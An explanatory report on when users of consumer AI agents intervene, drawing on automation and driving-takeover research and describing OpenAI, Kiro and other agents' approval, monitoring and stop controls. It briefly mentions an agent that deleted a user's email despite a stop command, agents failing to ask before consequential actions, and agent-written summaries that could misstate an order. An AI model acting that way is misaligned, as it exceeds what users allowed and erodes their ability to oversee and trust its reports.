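# Takeover points in consumer AI agents: when people step in, and why they often do not

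## What has to happen before a person intervenes

A consumer AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, acting on websites, files or apps for its user. People use agents to shop, book travel, fill in forms and tidy inboxes. Agents make mistakes, some of which cost money or destroy data, and their makers rely partly on users to catch them. A user can watch the agent work and intervene, which means pausing, redirecting, overriding or stopping it during a task. Most of the theory of why people fail to intervene comes from process plants and aircraft, where engineers and psychologists decades earlier encountered the same situation of a person watching a machine that is usually right.

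### A ticket for the wrong day

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two museum tickets for Saturday, and the agent opens the museum's calendar and clicks Sunday. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar booking to explain the controls in Magentic-UI, a research interface for an agent that operates a web browser. The user can edit the agent's plan before it starts and take over the browser while it runs, and must approve irreversible actions such as a payment. Each of these is a takeover point, a moment when the design allows or prompts a person to stop, correct or replace the agent.

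While the agent works, the user can read its step log, a running list of its actions, reasons and screenshots. Here an entry might read "Selected the date and added two adult tickets", which is true but doesn't reveal that the agent chose Sunday instead of Saturday. The museum's site accepts bookings for either day, so it shows no warning. The user can see the word "Sunday", but nothing marks it as wrong. This is a silent failure, an error that produces no warning, failed check or other outward sign.

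At the payment page, the agent shows a permission prompt, which blocks it until the user allows or refuses one action. The user, who has been answering email in another window, sees the right museum, the right number of tickets and a plausible price, and clicks "Allow".

For the user to have saved the booking at that point, six conditions had to hold:

1. A control exists. The design offers some way to stop or correct the agent at this moment. Here it does.
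2. The person is attending to the agent rather than to the email.
3. The person notices the sign, in this case one word in an order summary.
4. The person judges it to be an error. Someone who supposes that Saturday had sold out may read "Sunday" and let it pass.
5. The person acts before the harm. The time available, or time budget, runs from the first visible sign of trouble (or from an explicit request to take over) until acting no longer helps. A payment page will usually wait. An agent that is deleting files will not.
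6. The action takes effect. A stop command that reaches the agent after the order has gone through fails here, and so does one that the software ignores.

An effective intervention comes in time and prevents or repairs the error, and it needs all six. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a general framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reduce this to two requirements, that the overseer understands enough to recognise when action is needed and has enough control to carry it out. They warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means creates an illusion of control. The ticket buyer had the opposite problem, with a control that worked but no idea that there was a reason to use it.

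A small calculation shows how quickly such a chain loses cases. Take the control as given, and let each of the other five conditions hold 80% of the time when all the earlier ones have held. The figures are conditional on one another, so they multiply:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

If each of the five conditions is met 80% of the time, independently of the others, the person intervenes effectively in about 33% of cases. These numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment. Making one condition perfect, say with a stop button that never fails, raises the total only to 41%. Reaching 90% would take about 98% at every step. If people notice the sign only one time in five, the total cannot exceed 20%, however good everything else is. An experiment that supplies some of the conditions will therefore show a higher rate of intervention than the same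 people would achieve with a silent failure. A loud alarm, for instance, makes people much more likely to be paying attention and to notice the problem.

### Counting the needless stops

A user who refused every payment would have stopped the Sunday booking, but would also have bought no tickets. Any measure of intervention therefore needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of actions calling for intervention in which the person intervened. The false-stop rate is the share of harmless actions that the person stopped. Suppose three users each supervise 100 actions, 10 of which are wrong.

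| User | Wrong actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Hit rate | False-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 7 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 70% | 10% |
| Wary | 9 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 90% | 30% |
| Refuses everything | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 100% | 100% |

The wary user catches two more errors than the relaxed one and pays for them with 18 more needless stops. Whether the wary user is any better at telling right from wrong is a separate matter, and signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, can settle it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work. With $H$ for the hit rate, $F$ for the false-stop rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, sensitivity and criterion are

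$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

Sensitivity ($d'$) measures how well someone separates wrong actions from harmless ones. The criterion ($c$) measures how much evidence they want before they stop the agent. The relaxed user and the wary user both have a $d'$ of about 1.81 and differ only in the criterion, which is +0.38 for the relaxed user and −0.38 for the wary one. All of the wary user's extra hits come from a greater readiness to stop the agent, so a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out.

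The theory also gives the best criterion for a person who weighs the costs. If a share $p$ of actions is wrong, the person should stop the agent when the evidence is more than $\beta$ times likelier under "wrong" than under "harmless", where

$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{V_{\text{correct pass}} + C_{\text{false stop}}}{V_{\text{hit}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

and $V$ and $C$ are the values and costs of the four outcomes. With one action in ten wrong, the first fraction is 9. With one in a thousand wrong, it is 999. So as agents improve, a sensible user ought to demand stronger evidence before interrupting, unless a miss would be ruinous. Some of the errors that users let through are the price of a reasonable policy, and it would be a mistake to put every one of them down to carelessness.

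### Why watching is hard

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It argues that automating a plant leaves the operator with two jobs, monitoring the system and taking over when it goes wrong, and that people do both badly. Vigilance experiments dating back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Taking over is hard because people need time to work out what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to do this. Because automation can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is past control, Bainbridge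 concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and that a machine should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. The points about attention and the time needed to understand the situation apply well to consumer agents. The paper's concern that operators lose manual skills through disuse applies less well, since few people forget how to do tasks such as buying a ticket.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the difficulty people have when they must take over manually after automation has been doing the work. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, made the system fail, and measured how long people then took to decide. Slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness, or a poor grasp of what was going on. The amount of control people kept while working with the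 system made a major difference. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, because people who only watch a task take in less than people who are doing it, even with the same information. Showing users more information may therefore not solve the problem.

Which part of the work a person hands over also matters. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), Kaber and Endsley had thirty students clear moving boxes from a screen under ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In some of the ten-minute trials the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. Students cleared the most boxes when they made the plan themselves and the computer helped carry it out or did so alone, an arrangement that resembles what people want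 from an agent. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by the same two researchers and also with thirty participants, found that people recovered less well from automation failures when they had not been carrying out the task themselves. Both experiments used an artificial game, and in the 1997 one the system handed control back at each failure, so nobody had to notice that anything was wrong. The ticket buyer had no such help. The buyer's role matches what Kaber and Endsley call the passive information processor, who watches another controller's actions and accepts or rejects them. They count it among the roles to which people are ill suited.

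Complacency is reduced checking of automation that has usually been right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. They found much the same for automation bias, the tendency to follow a faulty aid into errors or to miss what it fails to point out. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias. They gave attention a central role in both problems. This matters for consumer agents because much of their appeal is that people can do something else in the meantime. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the twelve participants said they wanted to leave the agent running while they did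 other work. Better agents may not help either. Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators know less about what a system is doing, and are less likely to be able to take over, as the system becomes more reliable.

### Is a visible, interruptible agent under control?

There is a reasonable case for giving agents step logs and stop buttons. Only the user knows, for example, that Saturday was the day that mattered, and users often change their minds about what they want as the results come in. If they can see the agent's work and interrupt it, they can supply that knowledge when it is needed instead of spelling everything out beforehand. There is some evidence that this helps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of three agent interfaces, including Magentic-UI, in which agents with a person involved outperformed fully autonomous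 ones. The older research also leaves room for optimism. According to slides on a NASA training site, higher degrees of automation bring worse trouble when the automation fails, but transparency can reduce that trouble by supporting situation awareness, without giving up the benefits of automation.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human oversight of agents is often nominal. Agents produce plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can review them, and users who must approve one prompt after another develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention. The paper accepts that better tools and more transparency would help, but doubts that they are enough, because an explanation works only if the reader is still thinking critically, and it can itself be wrong or lead the reader to settle on an opinion too early. It also describes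 a possible feedback loop in which developers treat a tired user's approval as a sign of success, so training may push agents towards confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

The paper's boldest claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", is also its least supported for consumer agents. This is a position paper, and much of the evidence for that claim comes from programmers' accounts of their own work and from studies of chatbots and other AI aids. The more modest claim, that a user at the payment page is often not really checking, does not depend on a long-term decline in users' abilities, and research on vigilance and complacency already gives good reason to believe it.

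Mitchell and colleagues want safeguards that still work when the overseer's judgement fails, including breaks, rotations, audits and a separation between the person who oversees and the person who benefits. Most of these depend on having an employer. Someone buying a ticket at home both oversees the agent and benefits from the purchase, and has no one to take over. That mostly leaves safeguards the maker can build in, such as limits on what the agent may do without approval, or an automatic check that blocks the payment if the day in the basket differs from the day requested.

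A check like that would have caught the Sunday tickets even if the user wasn't paying attention. It seems better than relying on the user for payments and deletions, where someone can write the rule in advance. It would not have caught tickets to the wrong branch of the museum unless a designer had thought of branches. The user is still the only check on errors that nobody foresaw, and how well that works depends on how often ordinary people, busy with something else, notice the sign and recognise it as a mistake.

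## The takeover controls in today's consumer agents

To intervene effectively, a user first needs a control, which the agent's maker can build in. OpenAI has released a series of agents since January 2025, and its documents show how the controls changed as agents moved from a browser that the user watched to a cloud computer that runs while the user is elsewhere. Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity also have agents, whose controls may differ. The details below are about OpenAI's agents unless another maker is named.

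OpenAI's series of agents began with Operator, which used its own browser to view web pages, type, click and scroll. In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on the newer o3 (OpenAI, 2025). ChatGPT agent followed two months later and worked on its own computer, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), a launch post the company has since marked as outdated. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026) reported the July 2026 launch of ChatGPT Work, which gathers material from a user's apps and files to produce documents and spreadsheets. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that continue working between conversations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that dots were available worldwide on ChatGPT Plus, which makes them a mass-market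 product.

In any of these products, the user, the agent itself, or a separate checker (software that watches the agent and can halt it) can start an intervention. Each kind of intervention depends on a different one of them recognising when it is needed. A stop button doesn't help if the user is answering email instead of watching the agent. A confirmation fails if the agent doesn't recognise that its next action is important, and a checker catches only the kinds of problem it was built to detect.

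### When the agent stops and asks

Operator's basic safeguard was a confirmation request. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* explains that the agent should ask for approval before finalising any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. The agent then waits until the user approves, so an order is not placed while the user is away.

OpenAI says it trained Operator to ask for this confirmation, so the request depends on the model's behaviour, and the model can get it wrong. It has to recognise when the next click needs confirmation, which is easy when the button is labelled "Place order" and harder when a button labelled "Continue" charges a saved card. Futurism quoted an early user who complained that Operator "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to". One complaint doesn't show how often this happened, but it does illustrate the weakness of any safeguard that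 relies on the agent to decide when to stop.

When a site required a password or payment details, Operator asked the user to take over the browser and enter them in takeover mode. The user then returned control to the agent, a step known as the handback. OpenAI says that Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what the user entered in this mode. Operator also passed control to the user when it got stuck, according to Futurism.

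Takeover mode was meant to protect secrets, but it also involves the user in the task. Someone who must type a card number has to look at the checkout page and do part of the task instead of only approving it. Endsley and Kiris's finding that people take in more when they are active suggests that the buyer of the Sunday tickets would have had a somewhat better chance of noticing the mistake here than at an "Allow" button. This is an unreliable safeguard, though, because a person can copy sixteen digits without reading anything else on the page.

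OpenAI has since removed much of that typing. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced for dots on 13 November (*Release notes*, 2026), the user saves a card once. Before each payment, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and selected card, then authorises the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. A substitute payment credential hides the real card details from both the agent and the shop. OpenAI is rolling out the feature gradually to adult Pro subscribers in the United States.

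This is more secure than typing card numbers into a browser that an agent controls, but its effect on mistakes is less clear. A face scan confirms who approved the payment, not whether they read the screen. The four items on display would reveal a wrong shop or an absurd price. They would reveal a wrong day only if the item line included the date and the user remembered that it should be Saturday. If the agent writes the summary, it may list Saturday even when it has mistakenly selected another day. Text taken directly from the shop's basket would not repeat that error.

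OpenAI warns Wallet users that approving a payment does not confirm an order, and that they should check the merchant's confirmation afterwards. Users must respond to an on-screen prompt before the purchase, but no prompt requires them to make the later check.

Some tasks never reach a confirmation because the agent declines them. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions such as whom to hire from a set of job applications. ChatGPT agent kept a similar limit and blocked risky actions such as bank transfers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots leave the user to do jobs such as changing a password. When an agent refuses a task, nobody has to watch it, but the user has to do the whole job by hand.

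### When the user steps in

Users of ChatGPT agent could interrupt it, take over its browser or stop it, as The Decoder reported. Dots have similar controls. Keverenge describes an Activity View where the user can watch ongoing work and redirect it, and OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they can review the work, change its direction and pause the dot at any time. After a pause, the user decides whether to resume.

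These controls require the most from users, because nothing signals when to step in. Activity View can help only users who open it, and a stop command can fail, as it did with OpenClaw, an agent that deleted a user's email.

The design of always-on agents makes the first of these problems worse. A dot works between conversations and can "bring results back for your review" (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). By then it is too late to correct some errors. A user can still fix a poor paragraph in a finished presentation, but a user who reads the activity record at six in the evening cannot recall a message that went out at noon. For sent messages and deleted files, a step log is no longer a takeover point if people read it only afterwards.

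Since 28 October, OpenAI has let Pro subscribers in the United States exchange text messages with their dot, which also sends updates unprompted. These messages could bring a distracted user back in time to step in, but they arrive among the phone's other notifications. An update helps with a silent failure only if it happens to mention the detail that is wrong.

Users can also intervene in advance by setting rules. In dots, Custom Rules can require approval for particular actions or block them. Keverenge reports that dots use read-only tools for unprompted background research. An agent restricted to reading can waste time or reach a wrong conclusion, but it cannot send, buy or delete anything. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes users as setting the goals and defining what the dot may do on its own.

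A rule set in advance spares the user from having to be alert at the critical moment, but only if the user has anticipated the right danger. "Ask me before you spend money" is easy to think of, but most people think of "Ask me if the day has changed" only after they have bought tickets for the wrong day.

Rules can loosen control as well as tighten it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an approval card that appears when ChatGPT wants to act in a connected app, such as an email account. The user can deny the action, allow it once, allow low-risk actions or always allow. A person who picks "always allow" to get on with one task removes a takeover point from every future task that uses the same permission, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision about those tasks.

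### When separate software stops the agent

Operator had a third kind of stop, Watch Mode, which did not depend on the model's judgement or the user's initiative. OpenAI lists it among the safeguards for the o3 version. It requires the user to supervise the agent on high-risk websites such as email. The agent pauses if the user leaves the page and continues when the user comes back. ChatGPT agent kept the feature for tasks such as sending email.

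Watch Mode is the only one of these controls aimed directly at the second condition, that the person is attending to the agent. It can detect when someone switches to another tab, but not when they keep the right page open and look out of the window, and the vigilance research that Bainbridge drew on suggests that many will do this. The mode also removes much of an agent's appeal, since a user who must watch it write an email might as well write the email themselves. The requirement seems unworkable for a dot that works overnight.

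The same list includes a monitor for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or message. The monitor examines the current screenshot and pauses the run if it detects suspicious activity. This protects users who would miss the attack, since the hidden text may be invisible to them. It doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes by the agent, because a checkout page showing two tickets for Sunday contains nothing suspicious, even if the order is wrong.

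Newer checks come closer to addressing that problem. OpenAI lists a separate check before dots act as one of their safeguards. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, the model that powered dots at launch, came with additional monitoring for cases where an agent may have misread what the user wanted. Such a check could in principle have caught the Sunday tickets, but not if the user had typed the wrong day.

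Makers of programming agents have gone furthest in letting software answer approval prompts. Anthropic has built automated checking into Claude Code, and *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a similar feature in Amazon's coding agent. When the user's own rules do not cover an action, a language model reviews it. Kiro approves the action if it is routine, blocks it if the reviewer judges it unsafe, and asks the user if the reviewer is unsure. Giri and Raina explain that many users had grown so tired of approving each step that they switched on a setting called `trust-all-tools`, which let the agent run its tools without asking. A fallible reviewer is clearly better than no reviewer, but it may or may not be better than a careful human. The user is now asked only about the actions the reviewer is unsure of.

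AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) proposes a simpler way to ration the user's attention, which is to sort actions by their stakes and whether they can be reversed. The agent carries out reversible, low-stakes actions and offers an undo, and it collects reversible, high-stakes ones in a digest for the user to read later. A fixed rule decides irreversible, low-stakes actions. A person sees only those that are both irreversible and high-stakes. This is a design firm's opinion, and it cites no experiment to support its claim that a reviewer wears out "within the hour". But the scheme fits what is known about vigilance. It is awkward for consumer agents because a shopping agent's payments belong in or near the last group, and those are the prompts a user is most likely to see on a phone, halfway through something else.

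The table compares the products. Kiro is for programmers, but the table includes it because its makers have published figures on how users answer.

| Product | What triggers a stop | What the user sees | If the user is away | How the agent resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (2025) | Agent: passwords, payment details, significant actions, getting stuck. Checker: unattended email page, suspected injection | The browser, or a request for approval | Requests wait; Watch Mode pauses the run | User finishes typing, approves or returns |
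| ChatGPT agent (2025) | Agent: logins, high-impact actions. Checker: Watch Mode for email. User: interrupt or stop | A login or confirmation request | Requests wait | User logs in or confirms |
| Dots (2026) | Agent: orders. Checker: separate check before acting. User: Custom Rules, pause, redirection | Activity View; order details before approval | Permitted work continues; orders wait | User approves, redirects or ends the pause |
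| ChatGPT Wallet in dots (2026) | Every payment through Wallet | Merchant, items, total and card | No payment | Fingerprint or face scan |
| Kiro with "Approve for me" (2026) | Checker: unsafe or uncertain actions | A permission prompt when the checker is unsure | Routine work continues; prompts wait | User approves |

At almost every prompt in the table, the agent waits for an answer. This is the right default for a purchase, and it makes the user's absence fairly harmless. The risk comes from what the agent may do without a prompt. An always-on agent does most of its work this way, and the user decides how much to allow at the start, when they know least about how the agent behaves.

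### What the published figures measure

A maker who relies on confirmations needs to know how often the agent asks when it should. The usual measure is recall:

$$\text{confirmation recall} = \frac{\text{critical actions before which the agent asked}}{\text{all critical actions in the test}}$$

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* reports tests of Operator's confirmations using the January 2025 model. Those results are now out of date. OpenAI said that the o3 version used the same layers of safeguards, but recall depends on the model and its training, so the GPT-4o version's score doesn't carry over to o3, let alone to a dot running on GPT-6 Astra with access to a user's apps.

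Even a current recall figure would not account for needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% and drive its users to choose "always allow". Recall also combines critical actions where the agent has made a mistake with those where it hasn't. Users would like to know how often the agent asks when something has gone wrong. That rate could be lower than overall recall, because an agent that has misunderstood a page may also not realize that the next click is final.

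Above all, recall ends where the user's part begins. Call the share of wrong actions before which the agent asks $r$, and the share of those that the user then refuses $h$. If nothing else intervenes, the share of errors stopped is

$$r \times h$$

In a hypothetical case where an agent asks before 90% of its wrong actions and the user catches half of those, together they stop 45%. If the agent asked before 99%, the total would rise to just under 50%. If the user instead caught three quarters, it would rise to about 68% with no change to the agent. In general, once an agent asks reliably, further gains have to come from users catching more of the wrong actions they are shown.

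Kiro's makers report that in one week of interactive sessions with the command-line version, Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of the requests (Giri and Raina). That is about 158 requests per 1,000 tool calls, of which users refused about five. In the same week, 13.4% of sessions began with `trust-all-tools` switched on.

An approval rate of 97.1% could mean that people click without looking, or that nearly all the requests were fine. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests were wrong, and that users refused 27 of those and two harmless ones. They would have approved 97.1% of all requests and caught 90% of the wrong ones. If instead 100 were wrong, and users refused ten of those and 19 harmless ones, they would again have approved 97.1%, but caught only 10% of the wrong ones. Kiro's figures don't show whether its users supervise well or poorly, because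 judging that requires knowing which requests should have been refused.

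## Handover experiments in driving simulators

Driving researchers, unlike Kiro's makers, know when a person should intervene because they create the emergency themselves. They let a simulated car drive itself, put an obstacle in its path at a chosen moment, and time the response of the person in the driver's seat.

In most of these experiments, the car issues a takeover request, usually a tone with a symbol on the dashboard, when the driver needs to take over. The time budget here runs from that request until the car reaches the obstacle or some other limit of what it can handle. The request makes the driver's job much easier because it attracts attention and signals that something is wrong, but the driver still has to work out what to do and do it in time.

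### Five seconds or seven

Many later experiments borrowed their measurements from *“Take over!”* (2013) by Gold, Damböck and colleagues. The experiment went as follows:

1. Thirty-two BMW employees practised in a moving simulator, driving by hand and switching the automation on and off.
2. The car then drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers told the participants that the system was flawless and needed no watching unless it asked for help.
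3. Participants worked on a visually demanding task on a screen, in bursts of 30 seconds.
4. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved and uncovered a crash in their lane. At the same moment the car sounded a tone and showed an icon. Half the participants had five seconds before impact and half had seven. The middle lane was clear.
5. Cameras, an eye tracker and sensors recorded when each driver looked up from the task, looked at the road, touched the wheel, checked the mirror, and first braked or steered on purpose. Turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10% counted as deliberate, since smaller movements only steady the car.
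6. The researchers then judged the quality of the manoeuvre from the drivers' mirror and shoulder checks, their use of the brake and the forces on the car.

Takeover time is the delay between the takeover request and the driver's first deliberate braking or steering. A second group drove the same road manually and received no warning. After exclusions, 28 drivers remained in the automated group and 13 in the manual group.

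| | Five-second budget | Seven-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking, automated group | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering, automated group | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration, automated group | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration, manual group | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers with less time reacted sooner but generally worse. They braked more and checked their mirrors less, and three made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lane, so a car in the blind spot could have turned a successful takeover into a collision.

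The groups were small, and acceleration did not differ significantly between the two time budgets, but it did differ significantly between drivers using automation and manual drivers. Even with seven seconds, people returning from the screen task manoeuvred about twice as sharply as manual drivers who had only five.

A fast takeover can still be a poor one, because drivers can put their hands back on the wheel before they understand the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a systematic review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which the time people took to become physically ready to drive hardly changed from one scenario to another. The review suggests that this part of the response is closer to a reflex. Deliberate control takes longer, because the driver must first find out where the other cars are and choose between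 braking and steering. Similarly, a maker of AI agents who measured only how quickly users answered a prompt could miss whether they understood the situation.

### The slow tail

The largest collection of takeover times is a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. It covers 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, one for each condition. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

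Individual takeover times vary more than group averages. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-urgent handovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Twenty-six people drove a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Eriksson and Stanton advise designers to plan for this whole range, because an average hides the drivers most likely to run out of time.

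Suppose nine drivers take two seconds each to take over and a tenth takes twelve. Their mean is three seconds, but with a time budget of seven seconds, the tenth driver still hits the obstacle. Real takeover times are skewed in the same way, with most drivers reacting quickly and a few much more slowly. Zhang and colleagues point out that published means are also somewhat too low, because drivers who never react have no takeover time to include. They warn against using their results to choose a safe time budget, since accidents come from the extreme cases.

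Eriksson and Stanton's drivers had no reason to hurry, so 25.7 seconds does not show how long a slow person needs in an emergency. Across the experiments in the meta-analysis, giving people a longer time budget raised their average takeover time by 1.35 seconds. Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat. Some of the slowest takeovers are therefore sensible, but researchers who record only times cannot distinguish them from confused ones.

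How much time should a designer allow, then? Liang and colleagues treat the time budget as a sum:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

The buffer gives the driver time to carry out the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. In the experiments the review lists as examples, the recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Where takeover times were available, they averaged 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after the driver had begun to act, more than two thirds of the budget.

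Those recommendations had different aims, so their average has limited meaning. Some researchers wanted to avoid collisions, some wanted to keep traffic moving, and others asked people what they liked. In one comparison, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The review also argues that a time budget can be too long, because a driver who looks up and sees an empty road may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. It proposes a budget that adapts to the driver and the situation. The car would then have to predict a person's takeover time before making the request, and some of the signals that might help, such as heart rate, are still unreliable.

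### Which requests bring drivers back

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is the best way to isolate the effect of a single change. These are the results that bear most on the design of a request:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time | Experiments compared |
|---|---|---|
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster | 4 or 5 |
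| Vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster | 4 or 5 |
| Any request instead of none | 0.58 s faster | 6 or more |
| Driver can see the request coming | 0.54 s faster | 4 or 5 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster | 6 or more |
| Driver is holding a device | 1.33 s slower | 6 or more |

A purely visual signal is the weakest, since someone watching a film may never see it. The size of the benefit from sound is less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, removing sound from a typical request slowed people by only about half a second. Telling people where the hazard was did not make them faster, although it might still help them choose the right manoeuvre.

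Practice has nearly as large an effect as any signal in the table. Most of the experiments tested the same person more than once, so many published times look better than they should. A real driver may go months without a takeover request and then have to respond to one without recent practice.

The penalty for holding a device matters less for agents than it might seem. Much of it probably comes from drivers having to put the device down and reach for the wheel, whereas a user who approves purchases on a phone is already holding the controls. As in driving, though, a banner on a screen is a poor way to reach someone who is looking elsewhere.

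In *It's about time!* (2022), Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten concluded that drivers respond more safely when a takeover request comes earlier. They had the vehicle ahead swerve aside to reveal an obstacle, and compared requests issued 18 seconds and nine seconds before a collision.

Some evidence also supports staged warnings, which grow more insistent if the driver does nothing. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Llaneras and others in which drivers who ignored a visual reminder then had to put their hands on the wheel. More of them later intervened successfully when the car silently drifted out of its lane.

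### When the driver does not answer

No takeover request reaches every driver, so a car needs a fallback for when nobody takes over. UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for this in automated lane keeping, which lets a driver on a motorway stop watching the road. The UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted the regulation in 2020 for speeds up to 60 km/h and later raised the limit to 130 km/h.

Under the regulation, the car must make its request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still has not taken over, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request started. It switches on the hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², until it stops or the driver takes control. If there is a severe fault, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

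When the need for a takeover is predictable, such as at the end of the stretch of road where the system works, the takeover request must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand even if the driver never responds. If the car waits ten seconds for a response at 130 km/h, it covers about 361 metres. Braking steadily at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres, so the request has to come at least 19 seconds and 524 metres ahead.

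Having the car stop itself if the driver does not respond is a better basis for a design than an average takeover time, because safety no longer depends on guessing how slow the slowest driver will be. If Eriksson and Stanton's slowest participant again took 25.7 seconds, they would find that the car had already stopped. Stopping on a motorway is also dangerous, so the car gives the driver a chance to act first.

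### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

A takeover request works only if the car detects that it needs help. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues studied what happens when it does not. They ran three experiments with 106 Volvo employees, on a test track in Sweden instead of in a simulator. Each participant supervised from the driver's seat while a Volvo followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h, steering and keeping its distance almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around a filled garbage bag or an inflatable car in the lane.

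In the first experiment, 30 people received only general instructions, and the Volvo braked for the obstacle by itself. Six of them steered away from it. Eleven had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time during the drive, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other two experiments, with 76 people, tried to fix this. The researchers told participants to supervise continuously and explained that the Volvo had limitations. Sixty of them also had half an hour of training, which included a video about an obstacle that the car would not detect. Everyone received reminders when they looked away too long, similar to those in some road cars, and 30 people also had to keep their hands on the wheel. This time the car neither braked nor gave a warning.

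The reminders kept people watching the road, and nobody in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle.

Pipkorn and colleagues reviewed the videos of these 76 drivers to see how the crashes happened. The obstacle first came into view 11 seconds ahead, at the top of a rise. The car in front then hid it until about three seconds, or 60 metres, before impact. All but one of the participants kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to. Holding the wheel didn't make people steer any sooner either. About half of those who crashed never began to steer.

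Crashes were linked to what drivers expected the car to do. Afterwards, the researchers asked them to rate, from one to seven, how far they had trusted it to handle the situation. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust. The 26 with low trust typically began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.1 seconds for the high-trust group. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Some had waited for the car to brake, as it had done for the car in front throughout the drive.

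Trust cannot be the whole explanation, since 25 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. Participants also rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just driven into a garbage bag may explain it by saying they trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association, not proof of a cause.

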